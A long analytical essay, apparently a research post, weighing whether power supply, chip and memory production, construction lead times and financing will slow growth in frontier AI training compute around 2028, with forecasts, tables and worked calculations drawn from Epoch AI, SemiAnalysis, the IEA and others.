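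Only a few closed nuclear reactors are fit to reopen. Owners plan to restart Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa, with $4.4 billion in federal support, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Together they can generate about 2.2 GW, less than half of what a 5 GW training run needs. New reactors will come too late for 2028. Data center operators have conditional agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). Amazon plans to buy 960 MW from twelve such reactors, but they may not deliver power until the mid-2030s.

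A 5 GW system in 2028 would have to rely mostly on gas and on grid connections that developers have already secured, perhaps with batteries to let those connections support larger loads.

### Evidence that power is holding back construction

In June 2026, Gartner (2026), a market research firm, stated that power availability already constrained AI capacity and that grid supply would be insufficient for new data centers by 2030. It still forecast that data centers' power demand would rise from 132 GW in 2026 to 290 GW in 2030, or about 22% a year, so it evidently expects scarce power to make growth harder without stopping it. Gartner had also raised its forecast of electricity use in 2030 to over 1,200 TWh, from the 980 TWh that Gartner (2025) projected seven months earlier. TechRadar later cited Gartner's statement as a warning that data center construction could halt by 2030, but Gartner's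 forecast contains no halt.

TechRadar's headline claim that US demand outpaces supply tenfold is also misleading, because it compares growth rates. The insurance broker Howden found that data center demand has grown 19% a year since 2000 while the grid has grown 2% a year, but data centers still account for only about 5% of total electricity demand.

Texas offers stronger evidence, because officials there have stopped connections. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to join the grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing its first group study of large power users. It also stopped approving data centers of 75 MW or more to switch on. In September, Abbott halted environmental permits as well, writing that "no other state agency shall move forward with regulatory approvals" until the agencies had their information, according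 to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*.

The state resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but the grid pause was apparently still in force at the end of the month, National Law Review reported. ERCOT's findings are due on December 10, and the state's utility commissioners are to discuss them a week later. A pause of a few months would matter little for 2028, but new rules that slowed every later connection would matter more.

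Other local pauses have had less effect. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that moratoriums had mostly affected places with few data centers. Maine came close to a statewide ban but had less than 5 MW planned. That argument is weaker now that the pauses include Texas and Loudoun County, Virginia, a major center of the industry. The county's board voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

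Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site in OpenAI's Stargate program, is well funded but in serious trouble. Oracle plans to rent the $165 billion campus from a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl and power it with 2.45 GW of on-site generation. The original design used two gas-turbine plants, each meant to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter permits. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, state officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

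Fuel cells still need gas, and the site has no pipeline. In March, the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the planned 17-mile line cross state land. The pipeline company sought fast-track approval from the federal energy regulator but failed to resolve objections in time, and in May the regulator opened a full review. The target date for the pipeline has moved from August 2026 to February 2027, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues do not expect first power at the site until 2029.

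In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause for events outside a party's control. Oracle wants to defer payments if the site misses its planned 2028 opening but is not trying to leave the project, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The same month, the state's Supreme Court rejected challenges to the air and water permits, so the permit proceedings could continue.

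Delaying the New Mexico site to 2029 would directly limit the largest training run OpenAI could attempt in 2028. OpenAI's three big Stargate sites would together have more than 5 GW of site power, but about 3.2 GW without New Mexico. One of the other two, Shackelford, is in Texas and still unfinished, so any part of it that relies on the grid could be subject to the pause.

Some estimates suggest that such problems are widespread. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data center capacity may be built in the near term. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* cites an April Bloomberg report that only 5 GW of the 12–16 GW planned in the US for 2026 was under construction.

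### Evidence that supply will keep up

SemiAnalysis forecasts much faster construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) predicted in October that companies would add about 50 GW of data center capacity worldwide in 2027. It cited satellite images of 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, with more than 24 GW due to open that year. Most of the campuses were more than halfway done and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment.

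The investor Brad Gerstner had called an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW too aggressive and suggested about 25 GW, which he called a hunch. The 40 campuses alone would nearly reach his figure, so he can be right only if many of them open late or almost nothing else opens. But SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, so outsiders cannot easily check it, and a building with its equipment in place may still be waiting for power. The firm reported in June that its forecast for US technology giants' own sites at the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months, which shows that the forecast is stable but not that it is accurate.

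Other forecasts fall between these two or slightly below them. In April, TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counted more than 200 GW of announced capacity worldwide and forecast that companies would add over 100 GW in five years. The table converts each forecast to a yearly average.

| Forecast | Period | Average addition per year |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2027 | about 50 GW |
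| Gartner | 2026–2030 | about 40 GW |
| IEA | late 2026–2030 | about 28 GW |
| Gerstner | 2027 | about 25 GW |
| TechInsights | 2026–2031 | over 20 GW |

The comparison is rough because Gartner forecasts power demand, whereas the others forecast capacity. SemiAnalysis also appears to count fewer facilities, since it puts the total built worldwide up to 2024 at 50 GW, while Gartner puts 2025 demand at 104 GW. Still, a 5 GW training run would need only a tenth of a year's additions under the highest forecast and about a quarter under the lowest.

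The IEA's satellite data show that large AI sites can grow quickly despite the obstacles. The combined capacity of the 93 sites it tracks rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, or about threefold a year, and it expects them to reach about 50 GW when complete. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) describes the 17 GW as "inferred potential capacity", so the sites may currently draw less.

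The IEA also expects bottlenecks in power equipment, chip packaging and memory to persist for years, so its outlook for data centers' electricity use is more moderate. Its data support the view that large sites can be powered, but they don't support SemiAnalysis's forecast of 50 GW in one year. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes current growth as technically feasible until around 2030, which is compatible with both the IEA's outlook and SemiAnalysis's forecast.

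### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute comes from different ideas of what counts as planned capacity. Anyone with an option on some land can announce a data center, and developers often apply to several utilities for the same project. ERCOT's queue reached 474 GW in August, about five times the record demand on its grid. In September, ERCOT excluded projects totalling 302 GW from its first group study and conditionally placed 66 GW in its top tier. That 66 GW is still more than half of the world's present data center capacity.

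Construction can be very fast even if half of the announced projects are never built. TechInsights expects about half of the announced 200 GW to be built within five years, which would nearly double the world's capacity. Goldman's estimate therefore doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis unless both start from the same list of projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues discount a project until it has at least two of land, a defined source of power and permits. They also dispute the figure of 5 GW under construction in the US, and say that the two largest builders alone exceed it. SemiAnalysis is more convincing on this point, because construction can be seen from above, while a project can be announced with little commitment to building it.

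Knuhtsen and colleagues are probably right that local opposition rarely gets a well-funded project cancelled. But delay alone can limit training compute in 2028, because a site that opens in 2029 cannot host a run in 2028. Suppose developers would otherwise have kept increasing the power of the largest site 2.3-fold a year, or 5.3-fold in two years. If delays make that increase take three years, growth falls to 1.7-fold a year.

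Such a slowdown might not last. The IEA considers very fast growth less likely in the near term because of bottlenecks, but it says growth could be faster after 2030 as investment in energy equipment and chip manufacturing eases them. The slowdown Nesov describes begins when budgets stop growing, so more turbines would not end it.

Total capacity also doesn't show how large a single training run can be. The 40 campuses in SemiAnalysis's images average about 600 MW each, and the IEA's 93 sites will average about 540 MW when complete. A 5 GW run would need eight or nine campuses of that size, or two or three of the largest ones now planned, all under one developer's control and free of other work. Power will probably be the binding limit on a 5 GW run at a single site in 2028, since no known project is on course to have that much by then. A run split between sites is more feasible, and its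 size would be limited by how much of the new capacity one developer can get.

Power may also arrive before the chips do. Ontiveros and colleagues expect that memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028 if data centers open as fast as they forecast. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week, worries instead that AI companies could buy chips and have too few working data centers to put them in.

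## Chips, memory and building time

If enough data centers with power open in 2027 and 2028, the size of training systems will depend on how many chips developers can get. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all leading AI chips. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, asked cloud companies about the power supply for their planned data centers. They answered that they had started working on power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Supply chain figures support their claim, although buyers always have a reason to tell a supplier to expand.

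### From wafer to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and outsource most of the manufacturing. Production has four main stages and can grow only as fast as the slowest one, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. It etches their circuits into wafers, thin discs of silicon, with ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. TSMC then uses a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) to place logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. Epoch AI notes that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Finally, manufacturers test the packaged chips and assemble them into servers with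 ordinary processors, network chips and standard memory.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Extra wafers therefore take about four months to become finished chips, provided memory and packaging are available. Testing Blackwell chips reportedly takes three to four times as long as testing the previous generation, and Rubin chips may take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

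### Which stage limits output

The bottleneck has moved several times. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and perhaps HBM by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Designers could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but had to wait for new capacity to get more packaging or HBM.

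Logic chips became scarce in 2026, when the main AI chip families all moved to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are much higher than Epoch AI's 12%, partly because Epoch's figure also covers TSMC's older 4- and 5-nanometre lines and partly because the SemiAnalysis estimate includes the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers. That increase would give the AI industry over 40% more N3 wafers in 2027 even if TSMC added no capacity. After that, displacing every remaining phone and PC chip from N3 would yield only another 16%.

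TSMC cannot add wafers quickly because it lacks cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. Its building plans fit that estimate. In October, Wei said new N3 plants would start mass production in southern Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter, and in Tainan and Japan in 2028 (NOWnews, *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*). TSMC is also converting some 5-nanometre lines to N3 and expects capacity for its newer 2-nanometre family to more than double in 2027.

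JPMorgan expects TSMC to add 117,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual pace, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*, a Taiwanese news report. The world made about 280,000 wafers a month on 3- to 5-nanometre processes in the 2025 period Epoch AI studied. The shortage of logic chips could therefore ease considerably in 2028 if the new plants open on time.

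Packaging is harder to judge. In March, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing. But in September Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that it was still in short supply, and Wei said the same in October. The table shows TSMC's CoWoS capacity, with the values Epoch AI used up to 2025. Later values come from industry estimates reported by Tom's Hardware and from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which don't fully agree.

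| Year | Wafers per month | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 2.6x |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9x |
| 2026 | 106,000–130,000 | 1.5–1.9x |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 | 1.7–2.1x |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | about 1.1x |

The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need an average of 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month from TSMC in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily to the 2027 target, it will average 167,000 to 179,000, just below demand. Chip designers have alternatives to TSMC. DIGITIMES forecasts that similar work at two other packaging companies, ASE and Amkor, will grow 5.5-fold in 2027, and Amazon and Google plan to use Intel's packaging for some chips. Packaging will probably remain tight but won't be the main limit.

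The memory shortage looks more persistent. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times with the generation introduced in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. Each AI chip also needs more HBM than before. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than Blackwell. Memory makers have less reason to favour HBM now that higher prices can make ordinary memory just as profitable. Weak phone and PC sales would help only a little. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026, but the wafers used to make that memory would produce only a third as much HBM, enough for about a quarter of that demand.

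The chief executive of SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, said in August that the company expects the shortage to last until the end of 2030 and supply to be more balanced afterwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. The company benefits from this forecast because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts. But such contracts already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), so a developer that decides late to build a larger system will compete for the rest. N3 wafers and memory probably limit output together through 2027, and memory alone may do so from 2028.

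### World supply and the share of one run

Shortages have slowed the growth of supply but not stopped it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of further slowing in the data, but the effect isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales by July. Epoch AI's January estimate was higher, at 3.3-fold a year, because it went back to 2022 and so included the 2023 surge in H100 sales.

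More recent shipments show no sign of a slump. Broadcom, Google's partner, doubled its shipments of Google TPU chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than the capacity of Colossus 2. But some hardware improvements go into things other than raw speed. In the past year the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity, which matters more for training, grew only 2.6-fold.

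Total installed capacity tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The two growth rates should converge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, and each year's sales will make up 1 − 1/2.5 = 60% of all the capacity ever sold.

Training compute has grown four to five times a year, much faster than this. The training compute of one run is the product of the world's computing capacity, the share of it that the run uses, the length of the run and utilisation. If length and utilisation stay constant:

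growth in share = growth in training compute / growth in world capacity = 4.5 / 2.5 = 1.8 a year

On trend, one frontier run's share of the world's AI compute would grow from about 2.5% in 2025 to about 15% in 2028, and it cannot keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI guessed that one company could put 26% of US capacity into a single run. That is roughly 19% of the world total, because about 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US. A run on trend would reach that share around the middle of 2028. If the 2025 share was really half as large, the date would be only about 14 months later.

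DIGITIMES forecasts that companies will ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027. If each provides 2.5 H100-equivalents, the average for TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, they would add 65 million H100-equivalents and bring the world total to about 108 million. Nesov's on-trend system for 2028 would need about 15 million, or roughly 14% of that total. Faster chips such as Rubin would raise the total and so lower that share.

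Developers face the same limit with their total computing power. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If all three kept growing fourfold a year while world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need nearly all of it by 2028. Each can still give more of its chips to its largest run, because final training runs use only a minority of its research compute. That would extend the trend in training compute for a year or two.

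Chip supply could therefore slow the growth of training compute at about the date Nesov gives, even if money were no obstacle. This slowdown would be milder than Nesov's, because training compute can still grow about 2.5-fold a year once the largest run's share of chip supply stops rising, provided that supply grows at that rate. Growth would fall to Nesov's 1.4-fold a year only if spending also stopped growing.

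### The lead-time argument

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave another reason to expect slower growth, based on how investors behave. A thousandfold increase in computing power would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors will therefore prefer to expand in steps and see what each one earns before deciding on the next. Each step also has a longer lead time, which Edelman and Ho measure from the planning of a new model to its release, because larger systems need things that take longer to build.

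| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip plant substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip plant built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

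They use these figures to derive the rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. A straight line through the table's midpoints gives the same result.

Edelman and Ho apply the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace, reaching $1 trillion worth, about 67 times as much, would take ln 67 / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years, until late 2030. Adding one year per tenfold increase just once would delay this by only 1.8 years, to 2032. Edelman and Ho arrive at about 2035 because each round of investment has to wait for the one before it, so the delays accumulate.

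A simple model reproduces their date. Suppose each round multiplies the stock by 2.2 and takes

T = 1 + d × log₁₀(K / 15) years

where K is the stock at the start of the round in billions of dollars and d is the delay per tenfold increase, here one year. The first round takes one year, the third 1.7 years and the fifth 2.4 years.

| Value of the compute stock | Constant pace | With growing lead times |
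|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

By the fifth round, the value of the stock grows only 1.4-fold a year, but its computing power would grow about twofold because a dollar also buys more FLOP/s each year.

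The article is inconsistent about the size of the delay. Near the end, it says lead times might increase "by 4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold rise, as if eight months had been the main estimate. The table and the 2035 date both require about a year, so the eight-month figure is probably left over from an earlier version. In the model above, eight months would move the trillion-dollar date to mid-2033, and four months would move it to early 2032. Growth still slows in both cases, but the length of the delay depends heavily on a number that was only a tentative estimate.

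Edelman and Ho also raised objections to their own argument. Investors might not have to wait for sales if better benchmarks could predict a model's economic value. Money can shorten building times, as when xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. AI and robots might eventually speed up construction. Edelman and Ho doubted that all this would prevent a slowdown.

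### How the argument has held up

Data centers have gone up faster than the argument implied. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now expects it in January 2028, which would cut the lead time to two or three years. Abilene reached its planned size about two years after construction began, as its builder had intended. Ontiveros and colleagues cite Abilene, Amazon's site in Indiana and a Microsoft site in Georgia as evidence that very large projects are getting built, many of them on time. So gigawatt sites have taken about as long as the much smaller data centers in the third row of the table, or slightly longer. Not every site has gone this quickly, as the delays in New Mexico show.

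OpenAI also expanded faster than 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that its data center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Watts per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, so spending probably also roughly tripled each year. With threefold annual growth in each round, the model reaches $1 trillion in late 2031, about three years earlier than with 2.2-fold growth. Without growing lead times it would get there in early 2029, so growing lead times still delay it by more than two and a half years.

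The assumption that investors wait for results also looks weaker. Ontiveros and colleagues report that companies signed nearly $1 trillion of binding data center leases in the first nine and a half months of 2026, before the sites they were already building could show a return. When rounds of investment overlap like this, longer lead times delay each system, but the delays don't add up from one round to the next. The growth rate therefore falls only while lead times are getting longer.

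The forecast for the 2030s could still be right. In the original calculation, the stock is only about four months behind by late 2027, so little of the predicted delay would be visible yet. A few good years could also have encouraged investors to take risks they will later avoid.

TSMC announced its additional N3 plant in Tainan in October 2026 and expects mass production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. The table allows four to five years for a new chip plant, but Edelman and Ho based that estimate largely on the United States, where construction and permits take longer. TSMC may also have started preparing before the announcement.

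Memory fits the table better. SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a plant in Indiana that will package HBM. It expects to open the cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and begin mass production in the third quarter of 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *記憶體缺貨到2030年！SK海力士擴產不怕變過剩 揭「這次不一樣」*. That is three years from the start of construction, not counting planning. Its latest investment in South Korean plants runs until 2031. A memory plant started in 2027 on a similar schedule would begin production too late to supply a training system in 2028, however much a developer offered to pay.

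## How much money can go into one training system

Money could limit training compute even if enough power and chips are available. How sharp Nesov's slowdown would be depends on how much anyone will spend on one training system and how quickly price-performance improves.

### Nesov's cost series

According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024, or about $45,000 per chip, including servers, network and buildings. On the same basis, Nesov puts a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at $4 million, or about $55,000 per chip, and the whole Abilene site at $22–28 billion. Measured at the midpoints of the two ranges, the cost of a system rose 5.6-fold in two years, or 2.35-fold a year.

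A Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the cost of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s fell from $45,000 to $22,000. Price-performance improved by a factor of 1.42 a year, close to the long-term rate of 1.39 that Nesov takes from Epoch AI. Extending the growth in cost gives the figures for 2028 and 2030.

| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion |
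| 2026 | Abilene | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | System on trend | about $140 billion |
| 2030 | System on trend | about $770 billion |

A trend based on only two data points is weak evidence. The cost and speed figures also don't match exactly. At Nesov's prices, $140 billion in 2028 would buy about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s, slightly less than the 1.5 × 10²² he forecasts, because speed grew faster from 2022 to 2024 than from 2024 to 2026.

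Building costs are uncertain too. Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of site power is at the low end. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion in up-front costs for a typical one-gigawatt data center. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At the two higher prices, $140 billion pays for only 2.8 to 3.7 GW. Nesov later estimated $200 billion for 5 GW, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for everything else.

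### When budgets stop rising

The speed of the largest system grows with its budget and with what each dollar buys:

growth in speed = growth in budget × growth in price-performance

If the budget stays the same, the first factor is 1 and growth falls from 3.55 times a year to 1.4. Dividing one rate by the other gives 2.5, but this understates the change, because growth compounds. The better comparison is how long each rate takes to achieve the same multiple. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at 3.55-fold annual growth and 6.8 years at 1.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms gives the same answer:

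ln 3.55 / ln 1.4 = 1.27 / 0.34 ≈ 3.7

This is the sense in which Nesov calls the later growth 3.7 times slower. At 1.4 times a year, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

which leads to about 2050.

### Other routes to a date

One commenter on Nesov's essay built a rival estimate from the supply of chips, leaving prices out:

growth in training compute = growth in speed per unit of chip area × growth in chip area produced × growth in the share one run uses

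For the following three years, the commenter estimated yearly growth of about 3.3-fold (1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5), close to Nesov's rate. The first two factors multiply to 2.2, slightly below the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in new AI computing capacity. Once one run's share of world output stopped growing, the commenter expected chip output to grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per unit of area 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold combined. At that rate, a second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years, until about 2045.

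Nesov reached the same date by relaxing his assumption of a fixed budget. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. He assumed a similar rise by 2050, from $140 billion to $420 billion a year, and that two years of spending could go into one system. That system would cost $840 billion, six times as much as in 2028, which brings the date forward by about five years. Budgets would grow about 1.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, or about 1.55-fold together.

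The agreement between the two calculations is weak evidence because both depend on guesses about the 2030s and 2040s. The commenter thought that 1.2 for each factor was also quite possible, which would move the date to 2049. Nesov expects growth to be uneven, with a painful contraction in the early 2030s and faster growth afterwards from a lower level.

Several readers objected that Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, so competition could lower prices and give developers more computing power for the same money. Nesov replied by estimating the most this could help. He put the all-in cost of an H100 in a large system at about $49,000, including $33,800 for the server. If an implausible 90% of the server price were profit, removing it would save 62% of the total. This one-time saving would make systems about 2.6 times as fast for the same money and shorten the wait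 for the second 2,000-fold increase by less than three years. A later comment put Nvidia's profit at only about a quarter of a data center's cost. Removing all of that profit would shorten the wait by less than a year.

If prices fell before 2029, the contrast Nesov describes would be sharper, because more of the growth would come before the slowdown. Google already has much of this price advantage because it designs its own TPU chips. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v6e gives Google about 2.6 times as much peak performance per dollar as the average AI chip bought in late 2025. That estimate is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would probably pay more.

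Price-performance may also improve faster than Nesov assumed. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that it grows 1.49 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. It also adjusted for number format, so a switch to 8-bit training doesn't count as a gain.

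| Assumption after 2028 | Growth per year | Years for a 2,000-fold increase | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, fixed budget | 1.40x | 22.6 | about 2050 |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 1.49x | 19.1 | 2047 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 1.36x | 24.7 | about 2053 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.66x | 15.0 | 2043 |
| Supply-side estimate | 1.56x | 17.1 | 2045 |

Three years is a short period from which to project two decades, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year over nine years. A more serious limitation is that Epoch AI's figures cover only chips. Servers, networks and buildings make up much of a system's cost and may not get cheaper at the same rate.

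The spending plateau could also slow improvements in price-performance. One commenter pointed out that chips improve because manufacturers keep raising their research budgets, which AI chip sales increasingly fund. If sales stop growing, research budgets may stop growing too. Nesov granted that a weaker trend would deepen the slowdown, but noted that advances in chipmaking take many years, so the spending of the 2020s had not yet had its full effect on the industry. The dates in the table are best read as illustrations of how much growth slows. In logarithmic terms, even the fastest rate in the table is less than half as fast as 3.55-fold growth.

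### Revenue has grown faster than the premise allows

The forecast assumes that AI does not become a transformative commercial success. Nesov wrote in the comments that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns a technology giant on the order of $100 billion a year, which would not support a trillion-dollar budget for data centers. He contrasted this with AI that could replace a good part of human work, which would compete for some of the tens of trillions of dollars paid for labour each year.

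Together, the two leading developers have already reached the first level. In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put their combined revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI's run rate had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in twelve months, and Anthropic's from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July.

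The $65 billion comes from press reports and is unconfirmed. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts in such reports are too uncertain to calculate precise growth rates. When customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so Anthropic looks larger by comparison. Growth may already be slowing, since the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye leave open whether coding agents caused a one-time jump, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

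Spending on compute has risen just as steeply. In November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above the 2.35-fold growth in Nesov's cost series. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

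OpenAI internally forecasts data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, compared with 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW and a third of it goes to training, OpenAI would have 4 GW for training at the end of 2027. At $38 billion per gigawatt, this would cost about $150 billion, nearly matching Nesov's 2028 system. The forecast is ambitious, though, and OpenAI would have to put most of its training capacity into one system.

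### How Anthropic financed its data centers

Developers rent most of their compute, so they can use a $140 billion system without having $140 billion in cash, but someone still has to pay for it up front. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion US data center program. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the program. Investors had agreed to provide much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue surged.

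The largest deal pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU racks. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and lenders can claim the racks if the payments stop. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never lend much for racks that have not been delivered.

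Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, backs $30 billion of this debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers remaining losses on the backed debt up to a reported $29 billion. The main backed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion with no backing pays 8.5%. This 2.75-point gap somewhat overstates the value of Broadcom's backing, because holders of the backed debt are also repaid first.

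The buildings have separate financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent this capacity and pass it on to Anthropic. Google would cover part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stopped paying. Even with this protection, the debt for the Lake Mariner site in New York State carries 7.75% interest, which suggests that lenders see considerable risk in construction.

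Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. The evidence supports this for systems costing tens of billions of dollars, but Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW for leading developers through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost up to $690 billion. Only 13% of the first deal depended on Anthropic's credit without a guarantor. If Broadcom backed the same share of the debt as it did in that deal, it would guarantee about $600 billion, and investors might doubt that it could honour the guarantee in a general downturn.

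The terms of this deal allow a rough calculation of what Nesov's systems would cost per year. If a developer repays the full price K in equal yearly amounts over n years at interest rate r, each payment is

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The table spreads costs over five years at 5.75%. It leaves out electricity and staff, and it overstates the cost of buildings, which last much longer than five years.

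| System | Price | Payment per year | Share of payments for a 3.5-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $6 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion | $33 billion | $10 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion | $182 billion | $53 billion |

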